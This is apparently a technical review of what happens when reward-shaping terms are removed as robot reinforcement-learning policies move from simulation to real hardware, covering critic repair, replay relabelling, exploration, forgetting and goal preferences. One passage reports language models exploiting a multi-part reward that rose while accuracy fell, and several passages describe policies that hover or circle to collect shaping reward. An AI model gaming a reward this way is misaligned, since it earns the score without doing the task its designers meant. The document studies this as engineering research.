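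They saw the same effect when they removed the shaping term from a controller that had already learned to balance. They first increased its choice of actions from 3 to 33, which reduced the mean deviation to 0.77° before any further training. When they continued training with the unshaped cost, the deviation rose to 0.85° after two episodes and kept growing. Nine episodes after the change, they restored the shaping term, but only inside the margin around upright, and reduced the learning rate.

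Lange and colleagues report that this reversed the decline, although the deviation was still 0.93° at episode 179. The deviation fell to 0.60° by episode 280, after they narrowed the margin and raised the discount factor. This was a single run with several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the shaping term contributed. But their explanation is convincing, because the unshaped cost treats every angle inside the margin as equally good.

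In Vasan and colleagues' experiment, the rewards also left open how the arms should move. Policies trained with the guiding or the contact reward, neither of which depends on speed, had trouble slowing almost to a stop in the target, as the minimum-time task required. The guiding reward's distance term can't be the main cause, because policies trained with the contact reward had the same problem.

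### Which biases a success rate in simulation reveals

Before transferring a policy, engineers can catch one that stops short of completing the task by running it in simulation and counting successes. The keypoint policies of Ma and colleagues had a success rate near zero, and the dense-reward policies in *Support2Sim* never succeeded. A bicycle that circles forever and a controller that keeps spinning the pole would also fail this test.

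The total shaped reward cannot replace this count, because it can rise while the policy gets worse at the task. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes about language models whose answers a program scores, for example by running a unit test. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma's remedy is to make the reward depend on correctness, much as Ma and colleagues made the reward for depth depend on alignment. The extra parts were useful too. Verma reports that a search agent trained only on how well its answers matched the reference answers collapsed, while one with a multi-part reward did not.

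The success test must use the true goal. During the first half of their curriculum, Ma and colleagues counted reaching the raised target as success, so a high success rate at that stage did not mean that the policy could fully insert the peg.

A success rate of zero also doesn't show how close a policy came to succeeding. The dense-reward and sparse-reward policies in *Support2Sim* both scored 0 out of 128, although one could pick up a banana and the other could not reach it. If fine-tuning used only a 0/1 reward for success, both would start with almost nothing to learn from.

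Vasan and colleagues offer a rough guide to how many successes a learner needs at the start. In their simulated tasks, learning went better when the untrained policy reached the goal more often. They judged ten times in 20,000 steps to be enough, which they estimated would put a successful step in about one of every eight training batches. They then chose settings that met this standard on four physical robots, and all four learned from camera images within one to four and a half hours of robot experience. An engineer could use simulation to estimate how often a shaped policy reaches the goal in the same number of steps. However, Vasan and colleagues tested this guide only on untrained policies, and the shaped policy may reach the goal less often under real dynamics.

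Detours that end at the goal are easier to miss. An arm that takes three times as long as necessary still counts as successful unless the time limit is tight. The discounted true reward and the average number of steps to the goal both show the delay.

A success rate doesn't show how successful policies differ in style. Lange and colleagues counted both the run with a 1.24° deviation and the one with 3.25° as successful. To find such differences, engineers have to measure the relevant property directly, such as the angle of the pole, the speed on arrival or the contact force. Similarly, a 0/1 reward during fine-tuning favors one style over another only if style affects whether or when the policy succeeds.

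## What happens inside the learner when the shaping terms are set to zero?

A policy chooses actions from the robot's observations and does not take the reward as an input. Setting the shaping weights to zero therefore does not change the robot's behaviour until the learner's first update. If the policy succeeds less often on the real robot before that update than it did in simulation, the cause is the dynamics gap or a difference in what the robot observes, not the missing shaping terms.

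Those updates use more than the policy. A learner may also carry over from simulation its critic, a *replay buffer* of stored transitions (each a state, an action, a reward and the next state), the statistics it uses to rescale rewards, and its exploration settings. The shaped reward has affected all of these.

### A critic that expects the old reward

In an example chain, state s0 leads to s1 and s1 leads to the goal. In each state the agent can advance or stay. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9, so the true values are 0.9 for s0 and 1 for s1. An engineer adds potential-based shaping with Φ(s0) = 0.2, Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Φ(goal) = 0. This lowers each optimal value by the state's potential, so a fully trained critic has V(s0) = 0.7 and V(s1) = 0.5.

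After the engineer removes the shaping, the learner recalculates the value of every action in one full update, using the reward and its current estimate for the next state. Advancing from s0 earns no reward and leads to s1, so its new value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Staying in s0 is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it now ranks above advancing. The same update sets the value of s1 to 1, because finishing from there earns the full reward. In the second update, advancing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and staying is worth 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.567, so advancing ranks higher again.

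| | Advance from s0 | Stay in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped critic | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| First update after removal | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Second update | 0.90 | 0.567 |
| Third update (true values) | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Even shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged can cause a temporary drop in performance when it is removed. The critic trained with shaping gave s1 a lower value than s0 because an agent in s1 had already received the shaping reward for getting there. After the switch, the critic still gives s1 that lower value, but the agent no longer receives the shaping reward that offset it.

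Most learners move their estimates only part of the way in each update. If the chain learner moves every estimate by the same fraction, the order reverses only when that fraction is above one third. But real data covers states unequally, and early attempts contain many starts and few successes. With a fraction of 0.1, updating both actions in s0 five times before first updating s1 is enough to reverse the order. An agent that acts on the reversed order stays in s0, so it collects even less of the s1 data that would correct the order.

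The step size does not protect a learner with a separate policy network in this way, because each policy update depends on the difference between an action's target and the critic's estimate for the current state. Right after the removal, this difference is 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 for advancing and 0.63 − 0.70 = −0.07 for staying. The correct differences are 0 and −0.09. The first update therefore discourages advancing more than staying, however small the update is. In general, the difference equals the correct one minus the shaping reward F, so for a while each step of progress is penalized by the amount of its former shaping reward.

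Judging an action by the whole rest of the attempt avoids this problem. Advancing twice returns 0.9, and waiting a step first returns 0.81. These returns exceed the old estimate of 0.7 by 0.20 and 0.11, so advancing immediately correctly ranks higher. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, usually blends one-step and longer estimates, so it partly avoids the problem.

### Adding the potential back

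Adding Φ(s) to the critic's output in every state corrects the error. In the chain, this gives the true values, 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the first update then produces values of 0.90 for advancing and 0.81 for staying. Many learners compute their targets from a second, slowly changing copy of the critic, the *target network*, which needs the same correction.

The repair also works on a partly trained critic. Wiewiora's proof compares a shaped learner that starts from a table Q₀ with an unshaped learner that starts from Q₀ + Φ. When both process the same transition, the terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) enter the first learner's error through the reward and the second learner's error through its table. The errors are equal, so the two tables change by the same amount and always differ by Φ. Adding Φ to a partly trained table therefore gives the table that the unshaped learner would have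 reached from the same data.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. That is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict how fast two separate learners will improve, but it matters less for the repair, which concerns one learner whose data is already fixed. The equivalence also fails for potentials that change during training, as Müller and Kudenko point out, and this limit is more relevant to the repair. The proof is for tabular learners, so it holds only approximately for a neural network, in which each update changes the values of many states.

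Many robots learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for *entropy*, or variety in the policy's actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that potential-based shaping lowers the optimal values by Φ in this setting too, so the same repair applies.

If Φ depends on privileged information that the real robot lacks, the engineer can make the correction before leaving the simulator by training a new critic to reproduce the corrected values from inputs the robot does have. Alternatively, the engineer can set the shaping weights to zero while still in simulation and train only the critic for a while, with the policy frozen. This takes two full updates for the chain and about 50 for a task that takes 50 steps, because with one-step targets the value of success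 moves back one step per update.

### Why other shaping terms have no such repair

In the earlier example, an arm one step from the goal earns a bonus of 0.2 for every step it hovers. A critic trained on this reward learns a value of 2 for hovering and 1 for finishing. Without the bonus, the correct values are 0.9 for waiting one step and then finishing, and 1 for finishing now. The critic's value for hovering must therefore fall by 1.1, while its value for finishing stays the same. Because the correction differs between actions, adding a function of the state alone to the critic's values cannot make it.

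The engineer also cannot simply subtract what the bonus contributed. Subtracting all 2 units leaves 0, which is the true value of hovering forever. Getting 0.9 requires knowing that the best agent would finish on the next step, which is part of the solution to the true task.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved the general version of this for learning with an entropy bonus. After any change of reward, the difference between the new and old optimal values is the optimal value function of another learning problem. The reward in that problem is the new reward minus the old one, and its entropy term pulls the policy towards the old optimal policy. For potential-based shaping, the solution is Φ, which the engineer already has, but for other shaping a learner has to find the solution.

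An engineer who plans ahead can partly fix this problem. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a version of SAC whose critic has a separate output for each reward term and combines them using the reward weights. Setting the hovering bonus's weight to zero would leave values of 1 for finishing and 0 for hovering, which ranks them correctly. However, the outputs estimate what the current policy will earn, rather than what the best policy would. One step earlier, advancing and staying both get 0 from the success output, because a policy that hovers never succeeds after either action. The learner has to correct the last step before it can learn the value of the step before it. It also needs some examples of finishing, which a hovering policy rarely produces.

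### Whether the old critic is worth keeping

An engineer can also discard the critic instead of repairing it, as Yin and colleagues did when they restarted theirs from random parameters. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues tested this choice on six simulated manipulation tasks in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026). Starting from the same pre-trained policy, they compared a critic pre-trained on the same data as the policy with a randomly initialized one. Pre-training the critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Any early advantage disappeared as training continued.

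Dong and colleagues argue that the pre-trained critic is unhelpful because it evaluates the pre-trained policy, while fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is moving toward. To check this, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success and compared its critic with one from successful fine-tuning. The two critics agreed on many actions but still ranked some differently. The reward did not change in these experiments, so a critic perfectly corrected for the removal of the shaping terms could be just as unhelpful.

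This result probably doesn't transfer to every algorithm. The base policy in that work learns by imitation, without the critic. The critic trains a second, smaller policy that makes bounded corrections to the base policy's actions, and picks the best of the original and corrected actions. A random critic can do more harm in a learner like standard SAC, where the critic determines how the weights of the whole policy change. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) reset the network weights of a SAC learner when the reward changed. Training was unstable at first, then settled and reached a similar final performance. The experiment used only two random seeds, ran entirely in simulation and added reward terms rather than removing them.

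### Stored transitions with old labels

SAC and other *off-policy* algorithms learn from transitions that earlier policies collected, which makes them attractive when real data is scarce. Each stored transition includes the reward assigned when it was collected. If the buffer still has shaped rewards in it after the shaping terms are set to zero, the critic trains on a mixture of two reward functions. PPO avoids this problem because it is *on-policy* and discards old data.

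If half of the transitions near the goal have old reward labels, the hovering bonus of 0.2 acts like a bonus of 0.1, which is the break-even point at γ = 0.9. If three quarters have old labels, it acts like a bonus of 0.15, and hovering is still the best policy under the rewards used to train the critic, even though the engineer has set the bonus to zero.

Potential-based terms are harmless in such a mixture only if the share of old labels is the same everywhere, because the mixture is then equivalent to shaping with a smaller potential. Suppose the agent in the chain can also step back from s1 to s0. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 for moving forward and 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32 for moving back. If all the forward moves in the buffer come from simulation, with old labels, and all the backward moves come from the real robot, with new ones, then moving forward earns 0.25 and moving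 back earns 0. Going back and forth forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.81) = 1.32, more than the 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15 for going straight to the goal. The agent would circle like the 1998 bicycle, even though the engineer chose a safe shaping term and then removed it.

The solution is to relabel the stored data. Freitag and colleagues store two rewards with each transition, one for the task and one for the style of motion. They combine the two with the current weights whenever the learner samples that transition. The same approach works for removing shaping terms. If the simulation stored only the total reward, the engineer can still recompute the true reward from the stored states, as long as those states show whether the attempt succeeded. Adamczyk and colleagues show that relabelled data can also be used to learn the correction to the critic without new attempts.

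It is less clear how much the old data helps. When Freitag and colleagues emptied the buffer as the reward began to change, the average reward varied more during training but ended at a similar level. But they phased in the new terms over 200,000 steps, so the learner had time to refill the buffer while the reward was still close to the old one. An abrupt switch on a real robot would leave the learner with far less data.

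Relabelling corrects the reward but not the dynamics, since the stored transitions still show how the simulator responded. Wu and colleagues trained one version of their system with successful attempts from simulation but no successful ones from the real robot. Of the three reduced versions they tested on a pick-and-place task, this one had the largest drop in performance, and its critic gave lower values to real interactions. They suggest that it overfitted to a mix of simulated successes and mostly failed real attempts.

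### Reward scale and exploration

Many implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of how widely returns vary, which keeps the critic's targets a manageable size. Just after the switch, the divisor may still be around 50, roughly the discounted return of the arm that collects its peak alignment score forever. A success reward of 1 then reaches the learner as 0.02. As the divisor shrinks, the same success produces a larger scaled reward, so the critic's targets keep changing.

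Two papers warn about differences in reward scale in a related kind of pre-training, where agents learn first from rewards they generate themselves, such as for reaching unfamiliar states, and then from a task reward. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a mismatch can shift the critic's targets abruptly and cause early drops, so its method rescales the rewards to match. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) suggests, as a hypothesis, reinitializing the output layers of the policy and critic when the scales are very different. Matching the scale wouldn't repair the critic in the chain example, because its value for s0 is higher than its value for s1, and multiplying both by the same positive number keeps them in that order.

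Scale also affects exploration. SAC has a *temperature* that sets the weight of the entropy bonus against the reward, and its ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / temperature). If a dense reward gives the better of two actions a Q-value 5 higher than the other's, the policy chooses it with probability 99.3% at a temperature of 1. If the true reward makes the difference only 0.09, as in the chain, the probability falls to 52%. A learner that keeps the old temperature could therefore make a good policy almost random while following its objective correctly. Freitag and colleagues use a common version of SAC that adjusts the temperature automatically to keep the entropy near a target, which should correct the problem, but not instantly.

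Too little exploration is also a risk. A policy that leaves simulation with almost no randomness may repeat the same failed insertion on every real attempt and never earn the 0/1 reward. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) start with the noise level from simulation and let the learner adjust it while fine-tuning a policy for a four-legged robot.

### How fine-tuning erases skills

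The policy's weights may be good when the shaping terms are set to zero and still deteriorate afterwards. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent visits from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after doing well in the CLOSE ones. For the peg, the approach would be CLOSE and the insertion FAR. If the first real attempts fail during the approach, all the new data comes from the approach. The same weights also control insertion, so updates that change the approach can make insertion worse, and there is no new insertion data to correct it.

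A toy task in the same paper shows the interference with two parameters. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and moves right with probability σ(w × observation + b), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose pre-training taught it only the walk home. If it learned this through b = −3 with w = 0, it moves right 5% of the time in both phases, and learning to walk out means raising b, which makes it forget the walk home. If it learned through wc = −3 with b = 0, it already moves right 95% of the time on the way out. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was small, which favours the first solution, and when the apple was further away, because the agent then rarely got to practise the walk home.

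Their robotic experiment used a simulated arm that had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. The policy started with a 100% success rate on the last two stages but lost those skills while learning the first two. Plain fine-tuning ended up no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions on the wall stage, but its success rate had fallen to zero because it had forgotten part of the sequence.

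They tested four remedies:

- *Behavioural cloning* penalises the policy for departing from the pre-trained one on a stored set of old states.
- *Kickstarting* applies the same penalty on the states that the current policy visits.
- *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour.
- *Episodic memory* keeps old transitions in the replay buffer.

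With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. In the video game NetHack, the pre-trained policy scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning lowered that score, while kickstarting raised it to over 10,000. Kickstarting failed completely on the arm because it also held the policy to its old behaviour in the early stages, which pre-training had not covered.

Wołczyk and colleagues name slight changes in reward as one cause of this kind of forgetting, but none of these experiments changes the reward alone. The arm faced new stages, and the NetHack policy went from imitating a program to maximising the game score. They also note that the remedies can do harm when the pre-trained policy is suboptimal, because they stop it from improving. This difficulty matters more for shaped policies. A penalty for departing from a hovering policy preserves the hovering, and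 so does episodic memory if the old transitions still have their shaped rewards.

Daneshmand and colleagues limit the damage differently, by freezing the weights learned in simulation and training only a small correction to each layer. This reduces the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. The robot had no falls or other failures while fine-tuning a trot, compared with an average of 7.5 when they trained all the weights with the same safety system. They used the same reward function for every method. A small correction may be enough to adapt a gait to new dynamics, but their experiments don't show whether it could remove a bias such as hovering.

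### What prevented collapse on real robots

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on real machines. It reports more than 100 real training runs with SAC on an arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot that follows velocity commands, and a small race car that parks at a target. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the real machine, and ordinary fine-tuning often made them worse still.

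The critic is inaccurate in the states that the real robot reaches, and the policy moves towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. The new policy then visits states where the critic is even less accurate. This process has been called a downward spiral. In a simulated version of the race car, the critic's overestimates spread as performance fell.

The analysis bounds how far a critic error distorts one policy update. The bound is proportional to β × qᴹ × e, where β is the policy's learning rate, e is the critic's error, q is the fraction of that error left after one critic update, and M is the number of critic updates per policy update. If each critic update removes a tenth of the error, 12% remains after 20 updates. Lowering β from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduces the bound by another factor of 30.

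These design choices made the difference:

| Choice | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slower policy updates | One per 20 critic updates, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | With an update at every critic step and a shared learning rate, no robot improved |
| Warm start: real data from the fixed policy before any updates | 5,000 transitions for the arm and four-legged robot, 1,250 for the car | Prevented a marked drop on the car and four-legged robot; the arm did not need it |
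| Old data in the training batches | Half at first, falling to none | Faster and more stable learning |

Slower policy updates mattered most, because runs without them were unstable even with a warm start. As and colleagues reduced the share of simulated data from half to zero over five episodes, which kept learning stable without a warm start. They also restored the state of the optimiser and the target network from simulation. With the full method, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including resets.

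As and colleagues apparently kept the reward the same between phases. They describe no switch, and they state that the four-legged robot's real task matches the simulated one in every respect. The arm was rewarded for progress in approaching, lifting and moving the cube. The car was rewarded for progress towards the target, with a bonus for being within 0.3 m of it and two penalties on its actions. The collapses they saw therefore came from the change in dynamics. When they repeated the test between two simulators, with less friction or a soft ball in place of the cube, slower policy updates again made learning more stable.

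Changing the reward also makes the critic wrong at the start of fine-tuning, so slower policy updates should help for the same reason. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter version, which freezes the policy until the critic's error levels off. In the chain, freezing the policy for two full updates would avoid the reversal entirely. Old data steadies the critic only if its labels match the new reward. If the labels still include the shaping terms, the data would train the critic on the old reward.

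## Do policies recover when trained on the true reward alone?

In the few relevant experiments, policies that already succeed fairly often when the shaping stops usually keep improving on the true reward, while those that almost never succeed tend to make no progress. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. There is also some evidence that a policy can keep preferences it learned from the earlier reward even after its score recovers.

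### What a clean test needs

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts, in 30% of real attempts just after the switch, and in 60% after two hours of real practice. Those numbers don't show whether shaping limited the arm's performance. Engineers would need at least five runs to find out.

| Policy from simulation | Reward in fine-tuning | Dynamics in fine-tuning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
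| Shaped | Shaped | Simulated | Shows the effect of more training alone |
| Shaped | True | Simulated | Isolates the change of reward |
| Shaped | Shaped | Real | Isolates the change of dynamics |
| Shaped | True | Real | The usual procedure |
| Never shaped | True | Real | The standard for recovery |

Each run should get the same number of attempts, be repeated with several random seeds, and be scored on the true reward alone. The limit on attempts matters because a policy that keeps some randomness may eventually find the goal, so almost any policy would "recover" with unlimited data.

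The never-shaped policy is the hardest part of the comparison to obtain. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) includes a task called Unlock on which PPO and SAC never succeeded and a third standard learner succeeded 0.02% of the time. A shaped policy would easily beat a policy that had learned so little, and the result would not measure bias. A fairer comparison is a policy that learned from demonstrations or from potential-based shaping, which does not change how policies rank. Ideally, both policies would have the same success rate at the switch, so that they differ in behavior but not in skill.

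No published study appears to make this full comparison between a simulator and a real robot. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, where they used two simulated versions of a robot called Tycho. The first gave a dense reward, while the second had different dynamics and rewarded only contact. They also trained a policy from scratch in the second version. But the reward and the dynamics changed together, so either could explain a poor result there.

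They also had a real arm push a puck and kept distance terms in the real reward. Standard transfer of a policy trained to solve the task in simulation failed in all six trials, while transferring a set of policies trained to explore led to success in all six. Missing shaping terms can't explain those failures. Yin and colleagues and As and colleagues also saw performance drop with an unchanged reward, so a drop on the real robot is evidence against removing shaping only if there is a comparison run that kept it.

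A policy trained without shaping can also perform worse when it moves to the target system. In one set of experiments in *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (2017), both the simulation and the target system gave only a sparse reward for being close to a target position. The policies trained in simulation were unsuitable for the target system at first, but became optimal after a few iterations of fine-tuning. The tasks were fairly easy, since policies trained from scratch on the target system also learned quickly.

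The best evidence on removing shaping on a real machine with unchanged dynamics is still Lange and colleagues' pole-balancing controller. It became slightly less accurate when they removed its shaping term, but they did only one run and had no comparison policy.

### Removing the dense reward within a simulator

Two simulated studies switched from a dense to a sparse reward without changing the dynamics, and they got opposite results.

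Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained an arm to reach for a block and to lift it. The dense reward depended on the block's position, which a neural network estimated from one camera with an average error of about 1.4 cm. For reaching, the reward was 1 if the estimated distance d was 3 cm or less, and 1 − tanh(10d) otherwise, with d in metres. After a preset number of episodes, they replaced this dense reward with a reward of 1 for touching the block and 0 otherwise. They call this method Dense2Sparse.

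In the lifting task, the arm succeeded in 60% of attempts after training on the sparse reward alone, 65% with the dense reward alone, and 99% with the dense reward followed by the sparse one. In the reaching task, success rates were initially 95% to 100% with all the rewards. When the camera was turned by 10° to make the position estimates worse, success with the sparse reward alone fell to 33%, while the policies that switched rewards during training stayed at about 100%. These are averages over three training runs.

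The dense reward did harm here because it was inaccurate. When Luo and colleagues computed the same dense reward from exact positions and kept it throughout, the arm also lifted the block in 99% of attempts. A simulator normally supplies exact positions, so a policy trained there would not need to recover from an inaccurate dense reward. The experiment is still evidence that a policy can succeed almost every time after its dense reward is removed partway through training.

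In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied switching from sparse to dense rewards, but they also tested switching from dense to sparse. They describe their dense rewards as potential-based. The table gives final scores for three switch times, from earliest to latest, on scales that differ between tasks.

| Task | Dense throughout | Dense, then sparse | Sparse throughout |
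|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 139.7 | 140.8, 130.6, 142.4 | 142.5 |
| Cart-pole with a target | 3.9 | 1.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Six-joint arm with a target | 64.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 67.3 | 60.6, 62.9, 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 69.5 | 55.7, 57.3, 52.0 | 57.8 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.5 | 55.2, 57.3, 54.5 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 18.9 | 16.1, 17.2, 17.6 | 17.5 |

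Park and colleagues conclude that early training on the dense reward creates a bias that limits how well agents later adapt to the sparse reward. As evidence, they report that the network's internal activity in the playroom maze changed mostly during the dense phase and little after the switch.

If a lasting bias were the cause, agents that switched should end up worse than agents that never had the dense reward. In the mazes, 11 of the 12 scores after a switch are lower than the score for the sparse reward alone, but most of the gaps are small. The arm's results don't support this explanation, because it scored 0 both after a switch and when trained only on the sparse reward. It switched after 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 of 25,000 training episodes, when it may still have reached the target too rarely to learn from a reward for reaching it.

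The arm's SAC learner started with a mismatched critic after the switch, and stored data may have made its performance worse. Park and colleagues' published training loop for their main method saves each transition with its shaped reward and never relabels it. If they used the same loop when they put the dense reward first, the learner kept training on old rewards after the switch.

### Why the success rate at the switch matters

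If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02 and n = 50, that is 36%.

| Success rate p | Chance of no success in 50 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

At two attempts a minute, 149 attempts take an hour and a quarter, and 2,995 take 25 hours. With a 0/1 reward, a simple learner such as REINFORCE leaves p unchanged until the first success.

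Learning is also slow just after the first success. In the simplest model, a single number θ controls the policy, and the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.02 when p is 2%. A learner that changes θ in proportion to this slope takes about four times as long to get from 2% to 50% as from 10% to 50%. Many algorithms rescale the returns within each batch, which reduces this slowdown.

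Luck also matters when p is small. In 50 attempts at p = 2%, there is a 36% chance of no success, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. After an hour of practice, one policy may therefore have succeeded twice and an identical one never. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* reports that, in a task where a drone pulls a pillar, one learner succeeded very rarely and only with some random seeds, which is consistent with luck playing this role.

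An arm that always hovers has p = 0, so it gets no signal from the 0/1 reward however long it practises. Some randomness in its actions raises p, but only slightly if success takes several steps. Suppose insertion takes five downward moves in a row, and the hovering policy makes each move with probability 10%. The sequence then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at any given step. Over an attempt of 100 steps, p is about 0.1%, so 50 attempts will most likely all fail.

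A critic carried over from simulation can sometimes get the arm out of this trap. In the earlier example with a hovering bonus of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the shaped critic valued hovering at 2 and finishing at 1. Without the bonus, the arm earns nothing for hovering and stays where it is, so each full update multiplies the value of hovering by 0.9. After seven updates that value is 0.96, below the 1 for finishing, so the critic ranks finishing first even though the arm has not yet succeeded on the real robot.

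The policy can recover this way only if the critic learned an accurate value for finishing while in simulation and retains it during the updates. If the policy settled on hovering early, it may have produced too few examples of finishing for the critic to learn this value. Restarting the critic from random parameters also prevents this kind of recovery, because it erases what the critic learned.

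The success rate at the switch probably explains much of the disagreement between the two simulated studies. The lifting policies that Luo and colleagues trained only on the dense reward ended at 65%, and at that rate the chance of five failures in a row is only 0.5%. The rate may have been lower at the switch, but even a failed lift could teach the arm something, because the later reward gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. The six-joint arm in the study by Park and colleagues had only the target to learn from, and they switched its reward much earlier in training than would be sensible for a policy about to go to a real robot.

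Engineers can estimate p in simulation before a switch, but seeing no successes doesn't establish that p is zero. The dense-reward policy in *Support2Sim* failed all 128 test attempts at each task. A policy with a true success rate of 2.3% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 128 attempts at a task. The failures therefore don't rule out p = 2%, and a policy with that success rate may well succeed within a few hundred real attempts, while one with p = 0 will not.

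### Fine-tuning one policy under several rewards

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, compared what happens when the same policy continues with its dense reward and without it. They worked in simulation on tasks such as picking up an object and holding it still at a target point. Their reward was

k + ⅓ tanh(D)

where k is the number of the stage the arm has reached and D is a learned score. For each stage, a network learned to tell attempts that got past that stage from attempts that did not, and D is the output of that network.

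For the pick-and-place task, Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy from this training on new tasks with three rewards: the full learned reward above, a hand-written dense reward, and k alone, which removes the term ⅓ tanh(D). All three versions improved rapidly at first. The full learned reward gave the best results, slightly better than the hand-written one. With k alone, the results varied a lot between runs, which the researchers take as a sign that sparse rewards are limited even when the starting policy is very good.

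The starting policy did help, since agents trained from scratch on k alone had only limited success. But k is a much richer signal than a 0/1 reward, because the arm also earns reward for grasping the object and bringing it near the target. With success as the only reward, the runs would probably have varied even more.

The experiment provides little evidence about recovery from bias, because the term they removed was fairly harmless. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward per step is at most k + ⅓ in one stage and at least k + ⅔ in the next. Unlike in the hovering example, the arm never got more reward per step by staying in an earlier stage. Mu and colleagues' result is better evidence that dense feedback makes fine-tuning more reliable.

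A policy can also get its initial skill from demonstrations. *DenseReward* started with π₀, a large pre-trained robot policy, further trained on demonstrations of the benchmark tasks. It then fine-tuned this policy using PPO, either with the success reward alone or with a dense term whose total over an episode was comparable to the success reward. The dense term did not always improve on the success reward, so the success reward must have worked reasonably well alone, as expected from the arithmetic of p for a policy that already succeeds sometimes. No shaping term had biased this policy before fine-tuning.

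Some learned dense rewards still depend on early successes. The reward in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* favours behaviour that resembles past successful attempts, so it would not by itself help an arm that only hovers.

### Whether a recovered score means that the old preference is gone

All of these experiments score a policy on the task it is training on. A policy could do well on that task and still favour what an earlier reward favoured, as long as this doesn't lower its score. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured task performance and these lingering preferences separately.

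The agents learned to find an object in 8-by-8 mazes, using images of the maze. The object had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. An episode stopped after 200 steps if the agent had not found the object.

Brown and Young first used PPO to train 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, for 3 million steps each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave 108 agents in total, 96 of which had two stages of training.

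To measure preferences, they put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that the agents had never seen.

They summarised these choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)), so a 400-point lead gives a 91% chance. They fixed the score for reaching neither object at zero. To check that one score per object was enough, they fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score in about 90% of those remaining pairs. The score of a feature, such as blue, is the average score of all the objects that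 have it.

In the training curves that Brown and Young show, the reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly. In some cases it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. These agents recovered by the measure that robotics papers normally use.

However, the agents kept their earlier preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the agents trained in two stages, a feature that was only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents trained the same way but with a different feature in its place.

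Earlier training also affected what the agents learned about the new goal. If both goals were red and the second was a cross, the agent came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn, although their agents learned some features more easily than others.

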